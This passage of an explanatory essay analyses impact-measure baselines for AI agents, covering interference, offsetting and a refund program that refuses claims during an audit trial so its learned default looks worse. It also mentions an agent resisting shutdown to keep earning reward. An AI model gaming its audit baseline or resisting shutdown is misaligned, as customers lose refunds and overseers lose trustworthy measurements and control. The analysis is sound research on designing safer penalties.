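The number in brackets marks the last moment that the imagined history shares with the real one. The baseline includes everything that happened before that moment, so the agent is not penalized for it. The starting state includes no later events, so the agent is penalized for every change, even one caused by the weather or other people. The inaction baseline includes what would have happened without the agent. The stepwise baseline also includes everything the agent did before its last action. Richens and colleagues'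 sketch for repeated decisions has the same stepwise form, but replaces inaction with a standard treatment rule.

The function d also matters. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* takes the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

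where |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. Take a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2, and after it breaks both the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability gives 1 in either case, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. The paper also tests *attainable utility*, a measure from Turner and colleagues, which compares how well the agent could do on a range of other goals.

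### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300. They reported the results for the best β. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it did what they feared.

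In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the sushi off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, an agent can never again reach a state that contains it, so they took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. The researchers call this *interference*. It did not occur with either of the other baselines, because the person would have eaten the sushi even without the agent.

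In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so a world with a whole vase differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every step. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, which means undoing an effect of one's own earlier action so that the world matches the baseline again. Two versions avoided it because they count only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. The eighth version avoided it only some of the time.

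The stepwise baseline produced neither behaviour. The agent receives a single penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | What it includes | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing that happened after the start | Interference with two of the three measures | No offsetting |
| Inaction since the start | What would have happened without the agent | No interference | Offsetting with most penalties |
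| Inaction from the current step | The agent's earlier actions as well | No interference | No offsetting |

Krakovna and colleagues built these tiny worlds to bring out particular failures, but the failures do not depend on poor tuning. The agent earns the same reward whichever route it takes past the sushi, and whether or not it puts the vase back, so even a very small penalty decides what it does.

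### Rollouts and the open door

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness because it can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. One step after the action, the vase is still whole, so there is no damage to penalize. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent is never penalized for it.

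To catch such delayed effects, researchers use *inaction rollouts*. They simulate two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and assume in both that the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks in one future and not in the other, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later time, with decreasing weights. They replace the value V of a state with

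RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that would follow if the agent did nothing, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The penalty depends on what the agent does in the simulation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that jumps. The agent cannot prepare to land in the simulation, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

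The example of the golf shop clerk who deletes Bob's order on Monday night shows the opposite error. If she does nothing on Tuesday in the rollout, Bob gets no clubs whether or not she deleted the order, so the deletion still has a harm of 0. If she follows the shop's rule for paid orders, Bob gets his clubs unless she deleted the order, so the deletion has a harm of 1, less any discount for the delay. Rollouts can therefore count Tuesday's loss as harm from Monday's deletion, but only if they use the right rule for what the clerk does afterwards.

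*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that rollouts do not solve. An agent has to go to a shop and must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and it can avoid the penalty only by staying at home. Closing the door once it is outside does not reduce the penalty, because by then the baseline includes the open door.

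Vika (Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong) describes a version with traffic in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). An agent driving a car has to speed up to reach its destination, and the car then keeps moving unless the agent brakes. When the car comes to a red light with a pedestrian in the road, doing nothing means driving on, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

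In both cases the agent ought to undo something it did earlier, and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do so. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, counted from the start of the task. Under its definition, an interference incentive exists if, once the task reward is removed, some policy earns more of the remaining side-effect reward than following the baseline would. The paper's method rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline. The paper proves that this method creates no interference incentive in deterministic environments. In the sushi world, an agent without the restriction interfered in every episode, and an agent with it never did. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agents averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the restriction and 0.05 with it. The experiments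 did not include the open door or the vase offsetting.

Random events make the proof harder to extend. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the comparison should be with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over all occasions. The harm formula likewise keeps the seedling's weather fixed. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to make this comparison outside a simulation.

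### Good and bad offsetting

Returning to the inaction baseline brings back the problem of the agent that rescues the vase and then lets it break. In an appendix, the 2020 paper distinguishes the two kinds of offsetting by whether the effect being offset is part of the task. The agent should close the door it opened, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase, which was the purpose of the task.

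If the penalty is for harm, saving the vase is no longer penalized, because the harm formula counts only losses and the vase's owner has gained. But some tasks rightly leave a person worse off. Suppose a library's program has to collect a $5 fine from Bob. Bob is then $5 poorer in every later period than he would have been if the program had done nothing. The program can collect the fine, take its reward, and then lower its penalty by quietly paying Bob back. A stepwise penalty would not create this incentive, because it would count Bob's loss only once.

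The 2020 paper suggests solving the problem by giving the agent a point for every step at which the vase is whole, not just for the moment of rescue. The agent then loses more reward by breaking the vase than it avoids in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task complete. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning points after finishing the task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

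For tasks with infrequent rewards, Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The new baseline would include Bob's loss, so the library program would have no reason to repay him. It would also include any damage the program had done before earning the reward. If an agent earned rewards every few minutes, this method would be close to the stepwise comparison.

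Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to tell the two kinds of offsetting apart. If the task is to reach a certain goal, the model represents the effects of reaching it as variables that depend on the goal. The agent would have to leave those effects alone but could undo anything else. Under this rule, the program must not refund the fine, but the agent on its way to the shop may close the door. They present this as a direction for research and do not know how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal.

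### Work since 2021

They concluded that "offsetting is still an unsolved problem" and that the field needed a new baseline. This still appears to be true, and recent papers have mostly kept one of the existing reference points. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it never penalises inaction or penalises an action twice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use an early reference point, the moment the agent became available. They call the agent's performance detrimental if it falls below the value that people would have obtained from that moment on had nobody deployed the agent.

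Research on impact measures has made more progress on scale than on the choice of baseline. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes these measures as limited to simple environments such as grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since tested a related penalty on language-model agents, measuring it relative to a cautious action available in the current state.

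*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark for office software that doesn't require choosing a starting moment, because it doesn't compare the outcome with an imagined world. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs in which the model achieved its goal.

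Under this definition, offsetting does not help an agent, because an unauthorised change still counts after the agent has reversed it. But the agent also gets no credit for repairing its mistakes, and an unrequested repair would itself be unauthorised. The benchmark measures whether an agent kept to its permissions, not how much harm it did, so an agent with permission to operate a machine could operate it badly without doing anything unauthorised.

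### The pump

Suppose a pump runs by itself and keeps a person's well-being at 1. An agent takes it over, and from then on the pump stops whenever the agent does. The person stays at 1 in the period of the takeover. In every later period, the agent runs the pump at low power, which leaves the person at 0.4. If the agent stopped, the person would fall to 0.

The table gives the harm under each comparison. For the rollouts, V is the person's well-being and γ is 0.9.

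| Compared with | Harm at the takeover | Harm in each later period | Total after ten later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction since before the takeover | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Inaction from the current step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the current step, with rollouts | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the plain stepwise comparison, the takeover counts as harmless because the person is still at 1 when it happens. Afterwards the alternative is 0, so the agent appears to benefit the person by 0.4 in each period, much as the poisoner appears to benefit his victim by spilling the drink.

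Rollouts detect the takeover because the person would be at 0 in one future and at 1 in the other. The total of 0.9 looks small partly because the formula takes a weighted average over time; without the factor 1 − γ, it would be 9. The bigger problem is that the penalty does not depend on how the agent runs the pump. The rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing after the takeover, so an agent that intends to keep the person at 1 receives the same penalty as one that intends to leave them at 0.4. Once incurred, the penalty gives the agent no reason to turn the pump back up.

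The comparison with inaction since before the takeover does give the agent a reason to restore the person to 1, because doing so saves 0.6 in every period. This kind of offsetting is desirable, but the causal rule from Lindner and colleagues might prevent it. If taking over the pump was the agent's task, the person's loss is an effect of achieving the goal, and the agent would have to leave that loss in place.

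A penalty based on reachability could miss the loss under any of these baselines. The state in which the person is at 1 remains reachable, because the agent can still bring it about by running the pump properly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that the future-task and attainable-utility methods protect the agent's own options. In this case the agent keeps its options even though the person who depends on the pump has suffered a loss.

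An early starting point seems best for the pump, but the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Suppose the old pump would have worn out in the sixth period after the takeover. The baseline then falls to 0, and the total harm over ten periods drops from 6 to 3. But perhaps the person would have had it repaired, or bought a better one. After ten years, the comparison depends on a long chain of such guesses. Lindner and colleagues add that in chaotic surroundings even a harmless action can make the two histories very different, so almost everything counts as the agent's doing. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the two policies instead of two particular histories, but knew of no method that did this.

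A late starting point needs only a short forecast from the present state, which people can observe. But the present state includes the effects of what the agent has already done. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a baseline need not be safe or good, because the agent does not cause the bad things that happen by default. That is true in a world the agent has never affected, but not in the pump example after the takeover, when the person falls to 0 by default because of what the agent did.

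A compromise, such as starting the comparison one year ago, has both weaknesses. It requires guessing what would have happened over that year, and the takeover drops out of the comparison after a year, just as the care home's cuts dropped out of its residents' moving default.

"Since the start" leaves open which moment counts as the start. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over the controls of a moving car from a human driver. Its task starts with the car already on the road, so doing nothing from the start means a crash. For the pump, someone likewise has to decide whether the comparison starts before or after the takeover. If the agent's work consists of a series of daily tasks, each with its own start, the takeover counts only on the first day. The takeover also drops out of the comparison if the operator installs a new version of the agent and measures it from the day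 it became available. The new version starts with a pump that would stop without it, so it can leave the person at 0.4 indefinitely without this counting as harm.

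## Making one's own alternative worse

The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but he was never going to. Carlson and colleagues use this case against rival accounts of harm, and Beckers and colleagues use it to test their own.

Suppose Batman's well-being is 1 if nobody sprays him, 0.6 with gas in one eye and 0.3 with gas in both. Spraying one eye benefited Batman by 0.3 compared with spraying both, which the Joker would otherwise have done, but harmed him by 0.4 compared with leaving him alone.

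The benefit of 0.3 comes from taking the counterfactual comparative account literally, because Batman would otherwise have been worse off. On this reading, the same spray does less harm if the Joker would otherwise have done something crueller. An agent could therefore make its conduct look better by becoming disposed to do something worse, even if its options and the other person's expectations stay the same.

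The formal definitions give different answers depending on what the person applying them specifies:

| Batman's 0.6 is compared with | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the Joker would otherwise have done | 0.3 | Benefit of 0.3 |
| A default action of leaving Batman alone | 1 | Harm of 0.4 |
| The default utility of an unhurt person, with all three options in the model | 1 | Harm of 0.4 |
| The default utility of someone the Joker usually sprays in both eyes | 0.3 | No harm |

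Beckers and colleagues get the intuitive answer because they check whether any of the alternatives has a better outcome. They criticise Carlson and colleagues for considering only the "closest" alternative without saying what makes one alternative closer than another. But Beckers and colleagues' answer also depends on setting the default to 1. If Batman's default reflected what he could expect from this enemy, there would be no harm under their definition.

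One response is to accept both figures. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harm as being caused to be worse off relative to an explicitly stated alternative. On such an account, the Joker can harm Batman by spraying one eye rather than none, and benefit him by spraying one eye rather than both. This describes the case well, but a harm-averse agent still needs to know which figure to subtract from its objective.

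Another response is to avoid the comparison. Richens and colleagues discuss the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's view that people harm someone if they cause pain, disease, death or a similar bad state. On this view, the Joker harms Batman by spraying gas in one eye because it causes pain, regardless of what else he planned to do. Richens and colleagues object that someone still has to decide whether an action caused the bad state, which normally takes a counterfactual comparison. If the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both eyes, Batman would have been in pain anyway, so spraying one eye does not count as a cause of his pain under the but-for test. They also point out that a thief can harm a lottery winner by stealing half the prize, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

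### Committing to something worse

An agent can commit itself to doing something worse if it drops its plan, even when it would not otherwise have done so. Suppose the Joker plans to spray one of Batman's eyes on Tuesday, and would leave Batman alone if he dropped the plan. On Monday the Joker swears to his gang that if he does not spray one eye, he will spray both. Batman does not know about the oath. On Tuesday the Joker sprays one eye, as planned.

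If we compare each day's action with what would have happened without it, the Joker has done no harm. Monday's oath did no harm because Batman would still have had gas in one eye on Tuesday without it. Tuesday's spray counts as a benefit of 0.3 because he would otherwise have had gas in both eyes. But Batman would have been better off by 0.4 if the Joker had neither sworn the oath nor sprayed the gas.

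The oath takes less effort than the clerk's method. She had to keep customers waiting for a year to make a month's wait normal, but the Joker never has to carry out his oath as long as he sprays one eye. The oath also differs from leaving cash at home, because the Joker can still leave Batman alone on Tuesday, although he has made it true that he would not.

The oath has to be sincere, however. An empty boast does not change what the Joker would have done, although it might mislead someone who has to estimate it. A sincere oath also carries some risk. For example, there might be a 5% chance that something stops him from spraying just one eye, in which case he would spray both and Batman would lose 0.7 compared with being left alone. The oath's expected harm would then be 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, still much less than 0.4.

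The oath makes no difference if the default action is to leave Batman alone, because a causal model can represent the Joker doing so even if he never would. For the same reason, it makes no difference under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, provided that the default utility is 1 and leaving Batman alone is among the options. The oath changes the verdict only if whoever applies the definition has chosen what the agent is disposed to do as the default.

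### A default learned from the agent's record

Using an agent's past behavior as its default can seem reasonable when no duty or guideline applies, because past behavior is often the best evidence of what the agent would have done. Richens and colleagues note that their definition also works with a random default policy, so someone could record how often an agent has taken each action and use those frequencies as its default.

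Suppose a shop uses a program to handle refund claims. A customer's utility is 1 with a full refund, 0.6 with half and 0.3 with none. An auditor watches the program for a one-month trial, then uses the program's behavior in that month as the default policy. During the trial, the program refuses a fraction q of the claims and pays the others in full. After the trial, it pays half of every claim.

For each later claim, the default is a refusal with probability q and a full refund with probability 1 − q. Paying half therefore has an expected harm of 0.4(1 − q) and an expected benefit of 0.3q. The table also shows two scores that a designer might tell the program to maximise, both with λ = 1.

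| Claims refused in the trial | Harm per later claim | Benefit per later claim | Utility minus harm | Benefit minus twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| All | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the program refuses all 100 claims in the trial month, its customers lose 70 units of utility compared with full refunds. The audit doesn't count this loss, because there is no default until the trial ends. At 100 claims a month, the program then avoids a measured harm of 2,400 over the next five years.

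Refusing only some of the trial claims is less effective. If the program refuses four sevenths of them, the default is worth 0.6 on average, the same as a half refund. But the measured harm is still about 0.17 per claim, because the formula does not subtract gains on some claims from losses on others.

The two scores in the table rank actions identically when the default is fixed, because they differ only by the expected utility of the default. A designer might therefore drop that term, but it is no longer constant if the agent can influence the default. In the example, refusing every trial claim raises utility minus harm by 0.4 per later claim, and benefit minus twice the harm by 1.1.

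This affects even a program that intends to pay every claim in full after the trial. If it maximizes utility minus harm, its later score is 1 whatever happened in the trial, so it gains nothing later from having refused claims. If it maximizes benefit minus twice the harm, its later score is 0.7q, so it gains by refusing as many trial claims as possible and then appearing to have improved.

Payments for reducing consumption can create the same incentive. Suppose a power company pays a paper mill for every megawatt-hour the mill cuts from its usual purchases. The mill needs 100 megawatt-hours a day, generates 40 itself and buys 60. If it switches off its generator while the company measures the mill's usual purchases, the company records 100 a day. The mill then switches the generator back on and is paid for saving 40 megawatt-hours a day, although it uses and buys as much as it did before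 the scheme began.

The mill could increase the payment further by running idle machines during the measurement. An agent gains less from this tactic under a pure harm penalty, because harm cannot fall below zero. Once the default is no better than the agent's actual conduct, making the default worse does not reduce the penalty further.

### When someone else would have done the damage

The worse alternative can also come from another person. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account Alice has not harmed him.

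Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob and E be 1 if Eve does. Eve robs him if and only if Alice does not, so E = 1 − A. Bob keeps his clubs, which are worth 1 to him, only if A and E are both 0. Alice does rob him, so A = 1 and E = 0. If we change A to the default of 0, E becomes 1 and Bob still loses his clubs, so the harm is 0.

Alice's action affects Bob both directly and through Eve. Richens and colleagues block the causal path through Eve by setting A to 0 in the equation for Bob's clubs but keeping its actual value of 1 in Eve's equation. Eve therefore still does nothing, Bob keeps his clubs in the imagined world, and Alice's harm is 1. They call this the *direct harm*. The *total harm* is the harm calculated with no path blocked.

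Beckers and colleagues describe a military example with the same structure. A drone has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp near another camp. One camp holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. The refugees would have died either way, but Beckers and colleagues think the drone harmed them. Their test of causation supports this verdict by holding fixed that the rebels did not kill anyone.

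A variation on the tear gas case shows that the verdict can depend on whether we imagine away the Joker's act or its result. The Joker has only enough gas for one of Batman's eyes, and he sprays it. The Riddler has his own can and is tempted to join in, but decides not to. If Batman had not ended up with gas in exactly one eye, that would have been because the Riddler had sprayed the other, so Batman would have been worse off without that result. But if the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone. Imagining away the act therefore leaves Batman unhurt, and the harm is 0.4. Beckers and colleagues also find that the Joker caused harm, by holding fixed that the Riddler did not spray.

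Eve could also be Alice herself at a later time. Suppose Alice robs Bob on Monday, and would otherwise have robbed him on Tuesday. The equations are the same, so a default action of not robbing him on Monday gives a total harm of 0. To avoid this result, the default has to cover both days, or someone has to block the path through Tuesday's robbery.

One possible rule holds an agent's later actions fixed at what they actually were, so that the agent cannot use its own future misconduct as an excuse. Under this rule, a surgeon does no harm by removing an infected toe today when she would otherwise have had to remove the leg next month, because the infection would kill the patient if she did neither operation. But the rule fails when the later action would have been good. If the refund program pays Bob half today when it would otherwise have paid him in full tomorrow, holding tomorrow's payment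 at zero makes today's half payment look like a pure benefit.

### Who chooses the causal paths

Richens and colleagues respond to the objection that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom. They say that medical researchers make such choices all the time. In one of their examples, patients in a badly designed trial get extra care if they do not receive the treatment. Comparing the two groups directly would underestimate the treatment's own effect, so researchers exclude the effect of the extra care. This specifies which effect they want to measure without changing the definition of a treatment effect.

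Richens and colleagues also deny that they use causal paths to repair the but-for test. They say direct harm and total harm are answers to different questions, and they illustrate this with two stories. In one, Alice robs Bob before a better thief can. In the other, she shoots him before a captor can torture him to death. With outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0 in both stories. Richens and colleagues judge the theft by its direct harm and the shooting by its total harm.

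They justify this choice by arguing that Alice's effect on the captor should count because she shot Bob to stop the captor from torturing him. But the causal model contains no variable for Alice's reason for acting. A thief could also claim that she acted to save Bob from something worse. If she did rob him to save his other dollar, it is not obvious why the argument should work only for the shooting.

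A researcher can report both total harm and direct harm and explain what each measures. Choosing between them is harder when a single figure determines an agent's penalty, especially if the agent's owner makes the choice. An agent penalised for total harm can avoid the penalty by arranging for someone else to stand ready to do the same damage. If Alice paid Eve to wait nearby, ready to commit the same robbery, Alice's robbery would have a total harm of 0. Hiring Eve would gain Alice nothing if direct harm determined the penalty. But the penalty would also apply to the painless killing, which Richens and colleagues use total harm to excuse.

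Modellers who want to treat Alice's hired accomplice differently from the captor need to ask who made the alternative worse. Philosophers who study threats have considered this question in detail.

### Threats, offers and two baselines

Most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) explains it by comparing the victim's situation with a baseline, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. A threat makes someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer makes them better off. A robber who demands "your money or your life" makes a threat because his victim could previously have kept both.

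In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) examines two of Nozick's less obvious cases. In one, an owner beats his slave every day for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day he offers to skip the beating if the slave performs an unpleasant task, which the slave would prefer to a beating. Using the numbers from the tear gas case, let the slave's well-being be 1 if the owner makes no demands and does not beat him, 0.6 if he performs the task, and 0.3 if the owner beats him.

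The owner would beat the slave in the normal course of events, so the proposal is an offer that improves the slave's day by 0.3. In the morally expected course, nobody would own or beat him. The proposal makes him 0.4 worse off than he would be on a day without beatings or demands.

In the other case, a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says one day that the addict must also perform a disagreeable task. Nozick suggests that this is a threat, because the addict normally gets the dose for $20 alone. It might seem to be an offer when compared with the morally expected course, in which, as Zimmerman presents the case, the supplier would provide no drugs at all.

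Nozick chooses between the baselines by asking which course the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally expected course, and the addict prefers the normal one. A similar rule for harm would make the default whichever course was better for the person affected. This rule gives the intuitive answers about the golf clubs. Alice does no harm by keeping them from Bob, because he neither normally receives clubs from her nor has a right to them. Withholding them does harm a customer who has paid, because he has a right to them, and Batman's longtime caddy, because he normally gets them.

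This rule also limits what an agent can gain by behaving badly. Even if the owner makes beatings normal, the slave's default stays at 1 because the morally expected course has not changed. The protection is weaker when an agent owes the person nothing. For example, Batman can still remove the caddy's claim by withholding clubs until the caddy no longer normally gets them.

The normal course can be a poor baseline even when nobody has manipulated it. Zimmerman cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that, by this standard, a shopkeeper makes a threat just by raising a price. Zimmerman replies that the new price is unattractive but not coercive if customers can buy the same thing for less elsewhere. He therefore prefers, in some cases, to ask what the recipient could have done without the proposal.

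Zimmerman has a more general objection to the moral baseline. He asks whether an employer coerces workers by offering them a bad job when their only alternative is to starve. Nozick argues, in a later book, that the workers choose freely if everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman objects that people would then have to settle who had which rights before they could decide whether there was coercion, and by that time the answer would no longer matter. He thinks coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that it should be possible to explain this without first deciding what people owe each other.

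A moral default for harm has the same weakness, although the definition would still measure how much a person had lost. A moral default also does not work for the natural events that Beckers and colleagues count among the causes of harm, since nothing is morally expected of a forest fire. Beckers and colleagues think that Richens and colleagues rely on moral judgements when they insist that a thief harms a victim who gets the money back from someone else.

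### Who prevented the better situation

Zimmerman proposes an account of coercion that does not depend on rights. He accepts that the slave owner is making an offer, because the slave prefers what is proposed to his usual beating. But he argues that an offer can still be coercive if the person would strongly prefer a different starting situation. That situation must be feasible, and the proposer must be actively keeping the person out of it. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner is stopping him.

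Two owners of factories on the same island illustrate the condition. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the island, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job as the only alternative to starving. The other owner has reached the man first and made him an equally bad offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper has prevented him from looking for work on the mainland.

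An offer can be coercive even if the proposer did not directly remove the person from the better situation. Suppose someone takes the life jacket from a boat, knowing that a man who cannot swim is about to go out in it. If the boat capsizes and whoever took the jacket offers to rescue the man in return for his life savings, the offer is coercive. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it at an outrageous price coerces the sick. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, charging the same price would be exploitative but not coercive.

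If the proposer has merely failed to provide a better situation, a high cost to him can make that situation unfeasible. But if he is actively preventing it, his costs do not count, so the slave owner cannot argue that freeing the slave would be too expensive.

A similar rule for harm would ignore any worse alternative that the agent had created and compare the outcome with how the person would have fared without the agent's interference. The Joker could not use his oath as an excuse, because Batman would be unhurt without him. Alice could not cite a thief she had hired, but she could cite the captor who was about to torture Bob, because she had nothing to do with the captor's plans.

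An editor of the journal gave Zimmerman a pair of cases to test whether his theory could do without rights. In one, a man steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it in exchange for a disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it from someone with many cars. Years later the owner finds it, takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases the proposer has removed the other person from a situation they strongly prefer. The main difference is that the second proposer had a right to the car. Zimmerman admits he is not sure whether this makes the second offer any less coercive, and argues that a good theory can override a few intuitions.

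This reply is less convincing for a penalty on harm. When a shop's agent recovers stolen goods, it makes the thief worse off, so a rule that ignores rights would penalize the agent. Even if the agent was justified in causing the harm, as Beckers and colleagues might say, its objective would still count the penalty unless someone added an exception for stolen goods, which would reintroduce rights.

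Zimmerman's condition also fails when Alice has not hired Eve. It is satisfied if the person would have been in the better situation "but for the obstacles P erects", where P is the proposer. If Eve was about to rob Bob anyway, he would have lost his clubs even without Alice's robbery, so by this condition Alice has not prevented the better situation. The condition is a but-for test and fails in the same cases as the but-for test for causation. A rule for harm based on it would still need to block the path through Eve.

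In other cases the proposer's intentions also seem to matter. Zimmerman imagines two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with heroin trafficking, then offer to accept a guilty plea to possession. One has a strong case and thinks of the plea bargain only later. The other knows his case is weak and brings the trafficking charge to frighten the suspect into the bargain. Both have put the suspect in a worse position, but Zimmerman finds only the second prosecutor's offer coercive. The second prosecutor would never have brought the trafficking charge except to make the lesser one look attractive.

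The Joker's oath is like the weak trafficking charge, because he swore it only to improve the comparison. Zimmerman notes that in the prosecutors' case, nobody can work out what each man would otherwise have done without referring to his intentions. For a program like the refund one, a more direct test may be to run it for one trial month with a default that its conduct cannot affect, and for another with the default learned from its record. If it refused many more claims in the month with the learned default, those refusals would be poor evidence of what it would otherwise have done.

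## Keeping the default out of the agent's control

The refund program had a reason to refuse claims during its trial, because the auditor was going to learn its default from that month. An agent has a similar reason whenever its penalty depends on a default that it can lower. Suppose an agent maximises

U − λ × max(0, d − U)

where U is a person's well-being and d is the default utility. The penalty is a simplified form of the harm measure from Beckers and colleagues, for cases in which the person could always have done better. At present U is 0.5 and d is 0.8, so the agent scores 0.5 − 0.3λ. By giving up 0.05 of U, it can lower d to 0.45. The person then has 0.45, which matches the new default, so the harm is zero and the agent scores 0.45. It gains from this whenever λ exceeds 1/6.

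| λ | Score if the default stays at 0.8 | Score after lowering the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −2.50 | 0.45 |

Designers raise λ to make an agent more reluctant to harm people, but here a higher λ makes manipulation more attractive. While the person's well-being is below the default, raising it by one unit adds 1 + λ to the agent's score, and lowering the default by one unit adds λ. Helping the person therefore adds 11 times as much as lowering the default by the same amount when λ = 0.1, but only 1.1 times as much when λ = 10. If the agent could not change the default d, it would maximize the person's well-being at any λ.

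### A test for the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a *causal influence diagram*. This diagram shows the variables of a causal model as points joined by arrows, and marks which one the agent decides and which one, the utility, it tries to maximise. The test is for an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has over a variable if it could gain by choosing its effect on that variable separately from its other effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

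The golf shop has two such paths:

- the clerk's conduct → Bob's well-being → the clerk's score
- the clerk's conduct → the shop's normal wait → the default → the clerk's score

The consumer body wants the clerk to improve her score by improving Bob's well-being, but she can also improve it along the path through the default, by making everyone wait. Removing the arrow from the default to the score would mean giving up the harm penalty, so most repairs are meant to cut the path before it reaches the default.

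If the default is an action, the diagram needs another path, which runs from the clerk's conduct through the money in the till to what a refund would be worth. This path remains even if "refund the customer" is made the permanent default.

The test does not measure how strong an incentive is. In the numerical example, the agent has the incentive even when λ is 0.1, because it would lower the default if doing so did not reduce U. It leaves the default alone only because lowering it would reduce U by 0.05, which is more than it would gain. The modeller also has to know which variables affect which. An agent may still change a variable as a side effect when it has no incentive to do so. For example, a shop that is slow because half the staff are ill lowers its customers' expectations, even if it has no incentive to lower them.

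### Fixing the default in advance

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The system has an incentive to change users' opinions if that makes clicks easier to get. The researchers suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each user's original opinions. Users' opinions may still change, but the system no longer has an incentive to change them.

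A default utility can work the same way. If the care home's residents had a well-being of 1 when they arrived, an inspector can record that figure and keep it as the default. The home then gains nothing from making cuts so gradually that residents get used to them.

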